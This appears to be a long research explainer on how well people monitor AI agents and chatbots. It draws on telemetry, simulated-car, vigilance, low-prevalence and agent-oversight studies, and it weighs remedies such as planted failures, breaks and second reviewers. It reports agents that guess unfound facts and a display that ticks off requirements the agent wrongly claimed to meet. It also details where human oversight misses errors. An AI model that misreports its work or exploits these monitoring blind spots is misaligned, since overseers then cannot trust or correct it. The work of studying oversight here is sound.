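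A deployer usually can't correct for reviewers' mistakes from its own logs, because they don't show how many flags were false alarms or how many failures the reviewers missed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that when reviewers' reliability is unknown, one human verdict per answer is generally not enough to determine how accurate the AI is. The deployer can estimate the reviewers' hit rate and false alarm rate by having experts settle a sample of cases, or by having several people review each case in the sample.

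Neglect time has a similar weakness, because a fault can occur long before it becomes visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs of systems with several AI agents. The first fault typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically followed after another 67 per cent. In a 30-minute run, the fault would occur after about five minutes and become visible about 20 minutes later. The sample included only failures, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But a company that measures neglect time by when its bots visibly fail will set it too long.

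Better staffing can fix only part of this. In the earlier example, a warning algorithm and a monitor together caught 60 per cent of failures, provided the monitor reached every escalated case in time. If the monitor reached only 95 per cent of those cases in time, the total would fall to 57 per cent. Hiring enough people to reach them all would regain those 3 percentage points, but no more unless the extra time also helped the monitors recognise more failures.

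The formulas give better results when monitors spend less time on each intervention, even if they hardly look. If the monitor in the example spent 1 minute on each intervention instead of 2, fan-out would rise from 16 to 31, and the mean wait with ten bots would fall from 4 minutes to 30 seconds. If the monitor spent only 1.2 seconds, the average time Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, fan-out would be 1,501.

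## How does accuracy change as one person watches more systems?

The staffing formulas use a fixed hit rate, so they treat a monitor with 40 systems as no worse at recognising failures than a monitor with four. To test this, researchers have to give people different numbers of systems and compare how they do. Few have done so, mostly with hospital heart monitors and simulated cars, and they measured slow responses better than missed failures. (The Alibaba experiment doesn't help here, because it kept the number of chats per worker about the same.)

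### Heart monitors

Hospital patients who are at risk of heart trouble but don't need intensive care often wear a portable device that sends their heart rhythm to a central screen. This is called telemetry. In some hospitals a technician watches dozens of these rhythms, sometimes from another building, and phones a nurse when one looks dangerous. The job is much like a chatbot supervisor's, except that the failures happen in patients rather than software.

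*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomised trial with 42 technicians and nurses. Each person watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a laboratory for four hours. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients, but one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Participants also had to document events and make phone calls, as they would at work. The researchers timed how long each person took to report the fibrillation.

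Response times rose significantly with the number of patients. People monitoring 48 patients missed the goal of reporting fibrillation within 20 seconds significantly more often than people at every other load. Performance on the other tasks also fell as the number of patients grew.

A later slide presentation by Joines, King and Segall, *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*, lists five response times for technicians without labeling the loads or the unit. The times probably correspond to the trial's five loads and are probably in seconds, because Segall worked on both projects and the presentation later models technicians with 16, 32 or 48 patients. The table is based on that assumption, and on the assumption that the second figure on the slide is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differed from one another. The last two columns are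 rough estimates that assume response times follow a normal curve.

| Patients per person | Average response | Standard deviation | Estimated share over 15 seconds | Estimated share over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.25 seconds | 1.8 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 24 | 9.9 seconds | 2.1 | 1% | under 1% |
| 32 | 12.25 seconds | 3.7 | 23% | 2% |
| 40 | 11.25 seconds | 3.7 | 16% | 1% |
| 48 | 13.7 seconds | 7 | 43% | 18% |

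With three times as many patients, the average response took 48 per cent longer, but the standard deviation almost quadrupled. Most people slowed down by a few seconds and some slowed down a lot, which the average alone doesn't show. The estimates fit the trial's finding about the 20-second goal, but they are imprecise because there were only eight or nine people at each load and response times tend to include more very slow ones than a normal curve predicts. Chance could easily produce the small improvement between 32 and 40 patients.

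Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, a commentary published by a US health agency, read the trial as showing significant delays above 40 patients. That is a fair summary, but the trial didn't test any loads between 40 and 48. The limit also depends on how quickly hospitals want a report. With a 15-second target, the estimates would put the sharp rise in late responses between 24 and 32 patients, while almost nobody would have missed a one-minute target at any load.

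Equal increases in load also free fewer and fewer staff, whether they monitor patients, chatbots or cars. For 1,000 patients, a hospital needs about 63 technicians on duty at 16 patients each and 42 at 24 each, a reduction of 21. Going from 40 patients each to 48 frees only four technicians, and late responses became significantly more frequent at that step.

### From the screen to the bedside

A delay of a few seconds in noticing a problem may matter less than what happens after someone notices it. Sandau and Funk discuss a 78-year-old woman whose monitors were in another part of the hospital. The technician saw that her heart was slowing and phoned the ward, but her nurse was busy with another patient. While on hold, the technician watched her heart slow further and then stop. A second call went unanswered, and the technician wondered whether staff were already with her or whether the reading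 was wrong. The woman died. In an experiment on detection, this would count as a success, because the technician noticed the problem several minutes before the ward's emergency call.

In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (2022), Segall, Joines and colleagues followed up an earlier trial by simulating heart emergencies in two units at each of three hospitals. They timed the people at the screens in 62 simulations and the response on the wards in 128. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier and faster when the screens were on the ward, while experience made no difference.

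Responses were also faster when a third person passed the message from the technician to the nurse, perhaps because that person is easier to reach than a nurse who is treating a patient. The researchers also varied the technicians' workload, but they don't list an effect of it among their main results, and they acknowledge that they had trouble separating the factors they studied from everything else going on in the hospitals. The follow-up therefore doesn't confirm a limit of 40 patients, but it does suggest that a hospital with slow responses should look at its nurses' workload before hiring more technicians.

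An observational study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia similarly found that nurses with only one patient responded to bedside alarms faster than other nurses, and that responses slowed slightly with each hour of the shift. But hospitals tend to give a nurse only one patient when that patient is very ill, so the nurse may have responded faster because the patient was sicker or because the nurse was already in the room.

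Unlike these results, data from the Cleveland Clinic include a hit rate. Each technician there watched up to 48 patients, the load at which people in the trial were slowest. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the clinic's emergency teams were called to 979 patients whose heart rhythm or rate had changed in the previous hour. The technicians had detected the change and correctly notified the ward in 772 of these cases, or 79 per cent. The clinic didn't compare different loads, so the other 21 per cent can't be attributed to the number of patients. Some of those changes may have been hard to see on any screen. Ventricular fibrillation is one of the most conspicuous heart problems, so people who report it within 14 seconds may still miss subtler changes.

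### Simulated cars

Estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a Coventry University study, attributes much of this disagreement to experiments that mixed two jobs, noticing a problem and dealing with it. Dealing with a problem can take seconds or minutes depending on what it is, and while the person is busy with one vehicle, nobody is watching the others.

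The Coventry researchers therefore tested only the first job. They had 24 experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring watch three to nine simulated cars driving around a suburb modelled on Coventry. When something looked wrong, the participants decided whether a person needed to take over and, if so, passed the car to a separate remote driver.

Participants understood the situation best when monitoring five self-driving cars, and monitored best overall with five to seven. They took an average of 13 seconds to respond, which Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes as close to the time a person needs to evaluate a situation fully. Participants found clear messages from the cars helpful, but too many were distracting.

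With three cars, some people's false alarm rate went up, as they misjudged ordinary situations as needing a person and handed over cars that could have continued alone. The university suggests the task was too easy and made people over-alert. The experiment itself may have contributed, because people told to look for trouble expect to find some, and three cars give them less to find.

A fleet of 63 cars needs 21 monitors if each watches three cars, but only nine if each watches seven. If the pattern held outside the laboratory, the larger team would also need more standby drivers to take the cars it handed over unnecessarily, which would add to the cost. But these extra handovers don't make watching three cars less safe than watching seven. Stopping a car for no reason is usually a less serious mistake than failing to stop one that is about to hit somebody, so a company might reasonably accept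 more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

The press release says that performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars, while the paper's abstract says that people could temporarily manage up to nine without significant degradation. Both could be true, because a large drop can fail to reach statistical significance in a small study. Suppose 19 of 24 people caught a failure with seven cars and 14 did with nine. The hit rate would have fallen from 79 to 58 per cent, but the drop would not be significant by the usual tests. "Temporarily" matters too, since a person may cope with nine cars for a few minutes but not for a whole shift. A company shouldn't treat nine as a safe number on this evidence.

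The press release also states that one person can "safely" monitor up to five cars, which is a stronger claim than a simulation with 24 beginners can support. Trained staff might manage more cars, but they would also have to stay alert through long shifts in which almost nothing happens.

On a smaller scale, *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles* (Shoffner and Feng, 2024) compared monitoring one simulated vehicle with monitoring two. People detected failures about as accurately with two, but their workload was higher. They presumably kept up their accuracy by working harder, which is possible only while they have effort to spare. If so, a company that waits for accuracy to fall before it reduces the load will act late, and asking monitors how hard they are working could give an earlier warning. These were initial results, and they cover no more than two vehicles.

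*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review from Coventry, notes that some commercial models have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. It argues that remote work makes people less aware of the situation and less able to intervene in time, and that the gap between what is commercially desirable and what may be appropriate is widening.

The Coventry experiment suggests how many people Waymo would need if its staff watched the cars. If about 1,200 cars are moving at a time, as estimated earlier, watching them at seven cars per person would take about 170 people, plus colleagues to deal with the problems they noticed. Waymo had about 70 people on duty in February. The experiment doesn't show that Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per person is too high, because its staff answer requests and don't watch the cars.

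### Slow responses and missed failures

Responding late is different from never noticing a problem, and extra staff mainly help with lateness. But when there is a deadline, a late response can be almost as bad as a miss. If a refund goes out after 60 seconds, noticing the error after 70 is little better than never noticing it, while the same delay hardly matters for a claim that can wait until tomorrow.

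Studies of load are much more likely to detect slower responses than an increase in missed failures, partly because a response time shows how long a person took, whereas a single failure is either caught or missed. Suppose people catch 75 per cent of failures at a low load and 60 per cent at a high one. If each person faces one failure, researchers need about 150 people at each load to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The heart-monitor trial had eight or nine at each load, which was enough to show that people slowed down. A small study can therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy.

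Researchers could use fewer participants if they planted more failures in each session. But failures would then no longer be rare, so the experiment might not show the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detection during long watches for rare events.

Speed is also a poor measure of accuracy because monitors can get faster without getting more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. The researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that tested such a display by timing its monitors might conclude that each of them could oversee more agents, even though they would still miss about as many errors.

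### Why a limit from one task doesn't fit another

These studies measured different things and each covered only part of the range of workloads, so together they don't show a single curve in which people first work harder, then slow down and finally start missing things. With heart monitors, delays grew gradually and then late responses jumped at the highest load. With the Coventry cars, performance was best in the middle. Going from one car to two changed effort but not accuracy. In the earlier experiments with search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, but this benefit was measured by how much the robots got done, not by how many faults the person noticed.

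The number of systems one person can monitor varies mostly because the tasks differ. A person can watch 40 heart rhythms because each is a line on a screen and a dangerous one has a recognisable shape. Someone monitoring a car has to understand a street with cyclists, parked vans and other drivers, and someone monitoring a chat has to read it. If a chatbot and its customer together write 60 words a minute, a monitor who reads 240 words a minute can keep up with four chats but has no time left to check the answers. A limit of 40 taken from hospitals would therefore be ten times too high for these chats.

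Even within one job, the number of systems can be a poor guide to workload. *Hospital Technicians & Information Overload* (Haight, Wetz and colleagues, 2018) describes heart-monitor technicians who deal with 800,000 alarms a month and watch about 30 patients a day. The alarm figure must cover a whole team, since one technician position would otherwise get about 1,100 an hour. If half of those alarms are false and the hospital can stop them, the technicians' work becomes much lighter, but the ratio of patients to technicians stays the same. Workload can also differ between two companies with 20 chatbots per monitor if one company's warning algorithm raises an alert every minute and the other's raises one every hour.

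The limit of five to seven cars applies only to companies that also employ standby drivers, because the Coventry participants handed the car to someone else when they noticed a problem and went back to watching. If monitors had to solve the problems themselves, and each car needed 2 minutes of help every half hour, like the bots in the staffing example, seven cars would take up 28 minutes of every hour. The other six cars would go unwatched while the monitor helped one.

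People may also change how they work at high loads. In the drone study, pilots mostly reacted to alerts once they had more than ten drones. A monitor who does this has stopped watching and depends on the warning algorithm. In the earlier example, the algorithm and the monitor together caught 60 per cent of failures, and 20 per cent raised no alert. A monitor with a light load who also noticed half of the failures without an alert would bring the total to 70 per cent. With a heavier load, the monitor might answer every alert just as well but lose those 10 percentage points. The deployer's records of how quickly and how well monitors respond to alerts would not show this loss, because the extra misses would all be failures without an alert.

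### No such test yet for AI agents

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people different numbers of AI agents or chats to watch and counts the failures they catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports significant gaps in the evidence on human oversight generally, and finds that most work is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

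*ParallelPilot* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It compared a standard interface with a new one designed for programmers who run several coding agents at once. With the new interface, people ran an average of 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than with the standard one. They also completed more of their assigned tasks and spent 2.57 fewer minutes on the work. Their ratings of how much control they felt, and of how well their interventions redirected the agents, did not clearly change.

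Participants chose how many agents to run, so the number was a result of the experiment, not a load set by the researchers. They could add an agent if they were coping well or stop at two if they were struggling, but a monitor at work usually can't refuse the next chat. Finishing more tasks also doesn't mean noticing more faults, because someone who approves bad code will finish sooner.

The participants in *ParallelPilot* also expected to be comfortable supervising 1.44 more agents in future with the new interface than with the standard one. A company that sets its ratio by asking staff for such predictions has good reason to doubt them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on several tasks, some of which contained silent defects (faults that produced no visible error). How often people found the defects varied considerably from task to task, but their confidence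 stayed about the same. Most of them ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to supervise 1, 4 or 16 agents, plant the same faults in each group's work, and record hits, false alarms and response times. With one fault per person and a fall in the hit rate like the one above, they would need roughly 450 participants. An AI company could afford this, since Anthropic's experiment on permission requests had more than twice as many testers. The single-agent group would be essential because if people already miss many faults when watching one agent, reducing the number of agents per person can't raise the hit rate to an acceptable level.

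## Why do monitors miss failures they had time to catch, and what helps?

Monitors can miss failures even when they aren't busy. Anthropic's testers were judging one request at a time when they approved most of the dangerous commands. Psychologists have found four reasons for such misses, mostly by studying people who watch radar screens, luggage X-rays and cockpit gauges. People lose attention during a long watch, search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, stop checking a machine that works steadily, and let its answer replace their own judgement.

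### Long watches

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more and more signals as each flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on the attention of tank crews.

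Mackworth asked people to watch a blank clock face for two hours. As *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* explains, the pointer moved in short, equal steps, and people had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Someone who watches for two hours without a break therefore spends most of that time at the lower level of accuracy.

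When people's hit rate falls, they may have become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or more reluctant to report signals. Their false alarms often fall too, which points to reluctance. After half an hour they have learned that signals are rare, and they want stronger evidence before they respond. People seem to lose the ability to tell the difference only when the task is very demanding, for example when signals are faint, events come quickly or they have to keep something in memory. A supervisor who compares fast-moving chats with a memorised refund policy faces at least two of these difficulties.

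Experiments with several displays have given conflicting results. When the psychologist Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. But in experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. A deployer that tests its monitors at the start and end of a shift could find no decline because they were already missing failures at the start.

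People also detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of the total. A monitor who takes on more chatbots sees more ordinary messages per minute, which is a reason to expect them to miss a larger share of failures. The evidence is only indirect, because most of these experiments used simple flashes or sounds on a single display.

### Rare failures

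People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets people missed in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, as Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

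The effect can be much larger for very rare items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see.

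One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Some misses happen because a person who has answered "no" fifty times in a row presses "no" again before thinking. Letting people correct their last answer catches these mistakes in easy searches, but in hard searches people still miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

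Rarity also makes most of a monitor's warnings wrong. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 5 are faulty, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound outputs | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| Total | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

Only 4 of the 54 flags are right, or about 7 per cent. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, finding those four faults takes four and a half hours. With 20 faulty outputs instead of 5, about a quarter of the flags would be right. So as the AI improves, the monitor's flags look less reliable, even though the monitor works as well as before.

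A monitor who hears that 50 flags were a waste of time will probably flag less. Suppose the false alarm rate falls to 1 per cent and the hit rate to 60 per cent. The monitor now raises about 10 false alarms and catches 3 faults, so 23 per cent of the flags are right. A manager who looks only at the flags sees a threefold improvement, but missed faults have doubled from one to two, and nobody notices them until they cause trouble.

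### Machines that usually work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop checking an automated system that behaves consistently. In a flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched the gauges for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the software missed. For some people, the software caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between a low share and a high one. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent software were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating software.

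*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 people in more detail. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, and the software caught either 14 or 9 of them. Each one it missed stayed visible for ten seconds. People whose software alternated between the two rates were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with consistent software stayed well below that. In the last 20 minutes the software stopped working altogether. People who were used to consistent software improved but still did not catch up with the others.

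It made no clear difference whether the consistent software missed two or seven malfunctions in ten minutes. If the rarity of misses had been the main problem, people who faced seven should have done better. The researchers blame consistency, because it lets people form a fixed opinion of the software early. But there were probably only six people at each miss rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of rarity.

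When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. In these experiments, they became complacent only when they had something else to do. Taobao's workers, who supervised an AI while serving their own customers, were in a similar position, as are programmers who do other work while an agent runs. A full-time monitor of twenty systems may be just as prone to complacency, since the other nineteen also need attention, but Parasuraman and colleagues did not test that.

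Automation bias goes further than complacency because people use the machine's output as a substitute for looking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without one responded to 97 per cent of them. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although their gauges showed it was wrong.

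In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a problem that Mitchell and colleagues summarise this way: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 refunds a week and passes its failures to a supervisor. If it fails on one refund in ten, the supervisor practises on 100 cases a week. If it improves to one failure in a hundred, the supervisor gets only ten cases, likely the hardest ones. Most customers still benefit from the better chatbot, but the company can't assume that its supervisors will stay as skilled as they were.

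### People who oversee AI agents

Two studies from 2026 show how these misses happen with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the 36 participants each did six short programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a silent defect that passed the supplied checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. People could test the code, read it, question the agent and move on when they were satisfied. This produced 71 usable attempts at a task with a silent defect:

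| What the person did | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 | Missed |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Missed |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Missed |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 | Missed |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 | Not fixed |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | Fixed |

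In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, although all but six of these people had done some extra checking. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this. Someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance was not zero.

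In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Measures of activity could mislead a deployer too. People who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who failed. They also took nearly twice as long, but may have spent part of that time repairing a defect they had already found.

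Skill at the underlying work seemed to matter more than experience with AI. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. This fits Bainbridge's argument, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

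Rarity can't explain these misses, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind. People readily saw that the code was faulty when the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Such a warning may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it justifies further research but doesn't measure how fast caution fades.

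In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people had a web research agent run three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed answers were wrong. For six people, the agent guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three of them noticed, but none of the three arrived at the right answer. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show whether the number of tasks caused the errors.

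The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process, which is what a flowchart shows, looked reasonable.

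For the last study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a full display of the agent's work and tested it with 12 new people. They judged correctly 73 per cent of the time with the old display and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. When they rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, although with so few people even this gain is uncertain. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was mistaken, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

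### A survey of mental fatigue

Overseeing AI may also tire people out. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 workers at large American companies. Most of the named authors work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and researchers from the University of California, Riverside also took part, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has little reason to frighten them away from it, but it does benefit if they seek advice on organising the work.

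Fourteen per cent of workers who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Many described a "fog" or "buzzing" that forced them to step away from the computer, and some said they made more small mistakes.

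The survey collected people's own reports at one time, so it can't establish that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. Workers with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired. The survey also didn't test whether tired people missed more of the AI's errors. Reading and interpreting AI-written text, for example, counted as high oversight, while letting an agent handle administrative tasks did not. These tasks differ in the kind of work, not the number of systems. However, Axios reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. According to Search Engine Journal, the researchers recommend limiting the number of agents per worker. That is sensible, but the survey doesn't show what the limit should be.

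### Alerts

The Coventry experiment with three to nine simulated cars also tested an alert. Few experiments have tested a remedy on people watching several systems at once. Each car's video had a coloured border that normally turned amber when the car had stood still for ten seconds (Bogg and Birrell, 2026, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*). In each 15-minute trial, the researchers left out the amber signal for one car's final stop. Half of these stops required a person to step in, and the other half were harmless delays.

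Bogg and Birrell found that people stepped in less often with the alert than without it, whether or not the car needed help. They had expected people to overlook more stuck cars without the alert. Participants had learned that amber meant the car had stopped but was expected to move again soon, so the alert partly reassured them, which helps to explain why they stepped in less.

Participants also relied heavily on the cars' text messages. They helped 92 per cent of the time when a message requested it, and did not intervene 94 per cent of the time when there was no request. Most unnecessary interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, because these stops were long and participants could not see what was happening. Some participants suggested adding a camera inside the car or more messages.

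Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirmation when everything is going as expected and no message when it is unsure. This fits their results, but a car that was confidently wrong would still send the confirmation. The experiment also doesn't show how people would perform if they had never used the alert, since participants who were used to it may have taken its absence to mean something was broken. The comparison combines all fleet sizes, so it can't show whether the alert mattered more with nine cars than with three.

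### Planted failures

If people miss failures because failures are rare, a deployer can plant some to make them more common. Wolfe's group tried this after several other remedies had failed. People searched 1,000 luggage images, 2 per cent of which contained a target. Ten times during the search, the researchers inserted 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people whether they had answered correctly. The miss rate on the ordinary images was then no higher than on the inserted ones. But false alarms rose, so people had mainly become more willing to report a target. In later experiments, airport screeners and specialists who look for cervical cancer also became better at telling targets from harmless images.

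Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted cases through the work instead of presenting them in bursts. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted images that all contained a T raised the overall share to 25 per cent. Students found more of the real Ts when planted images were included, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

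The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both T and O, planted cases helped mainly with the letter that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students' eyes went to shapes that resembled the planted targets, and that they did not inspect more of each image. If the same holds for chatbots, planting wrong refunds would make monitors better at spotting wrong refunds but no better at noticing that a chatbot has revealed someone's address. A company would need to plant many kinds of failure, and it could still plant only the kinds it had thought of.

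Planting faults also takes up a lot of a monitor's time. In the example with 5 faults in 1,000 outputs, a company would have to add about 106 planted faults to make one output in ten faulty, and faults would still be rare enough for people to miss many of them. Raising the share to 44 per cent, as Chen and Howe did, would take nearly 780.

Airports already use planted cases, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. Software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and screeners whose monthly results fall too low must take further training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for people monitoring AI agents, who would take a break or be retrained after missing a planted error. Deployers could also use the results to estimate the share of real errors that monitors catch, though the estimate would be too high if the planted errors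 were easier to spot. Researchers tested how planted cases affect detection with one image at a time, so the effect on someone who follows twenty chats remains uncertain.

Becker and colleagues also review other attempts to help people find rare targets, most of which failed:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at | No more thorough search and no fewer misses |
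| Making people wait before they could answer | Rare targets still more likely to be missed |
| Showing half of the items at a time | No improvement |
| Filming people as they searched | Better detection overall, but the same disadvantage for rare targets |
| Asking which item looks most like the target | No disadvantage for rare targets, but people pick out an item in every image |
| Asking afterwards whether that item really is the target | The disadvantage returned |

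The enforced wait failed, which suggests that designers can't rely on a longer time window alone to prevent misses. Giving a monitor 60 seconds instead of 30 helps if the monitor would otherwise arrive too late, but a monitor who has already decided that nothing is wrong may spend the extra time waiting for the button to become active.

Showing people their mistakes may help them catch failures by AI agents. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after three of the six tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and one participant reported suspecting a trap after seeing the results. At work, a monitor usually learns about a missed failure weeks later or never, so a deployer wanting this benefit would have to plant failures or have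 experts re-examine a sample of the work.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks have some experimental support. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of research since Mackworth, mentions an early study in which people responded more and more slowly over 40 to 50 minutes but improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts for people who oversee AI agents, but don't measure the effect of any of these.

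The early experiments suggest that monitors would need frequent breaks. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work, which is generous for the industry. But if they had to watch continuously, most of the decline in their attention would happen well before the break. May Mobility's schedule requires just over ten people to keep nine at their screens. A schedule with ten minutes off after every 30 would require 12.

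Rotating monitors is harder when each person watches many systems, because the next monitor has to learn what every system has been doing, which for chats means reading each conversation so far. If monitors changed over every half hour and spent the first five minutes catching up, a company could lose much of the benefit of rotation. It could avoid some of this loss by letting a monitor finish the open cases while new ones go to a rested colleague.

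### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different failures. If each catches 80 per cent of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe's group in which two searchers together missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed, since another study found that a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect.

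Overlapping misses also explain why Anthropic's testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A deployer should choose a second reviewer who works differently from the first. For example, the second could check the customer's account while the first reads the chat.

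Two reviewers also produce more false alarms if either can flag an output. In the example with 1,000 outputs, false alarms would rise from about 50 to as many as 97. The breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia, deals with this by having a third radiologist decide when the first two disagree, which takes still more time.

In a laboratory study, Chen and Howe compared having two people search every image with having one person search it and use the time saved to search planted images, which kept the workload about the same. With realistic pictures of tumours, planted cases led to more hits but also more false alarms, and people were about equally good at telling tumours from harmless spots under both arrangements. Chen and Howe had hoped to test planted cases in a clinical trial but decided against recommending one. The study had only seven pairs of searchers, all young volunteers rather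 than radiologists, so it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either method. None of the searchers had to follow several images at once.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This should prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it leaves a record of how often the person and the machine disagree. They report no measured effect for people who oversee agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike such designs.

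The method requires the person to do the work that the machine was supposed to save. Doctors at Cigna, for example, would have had to open every patient's file. This is hardly possible for live chats, since the chatbot's answer has already gone to the customer.

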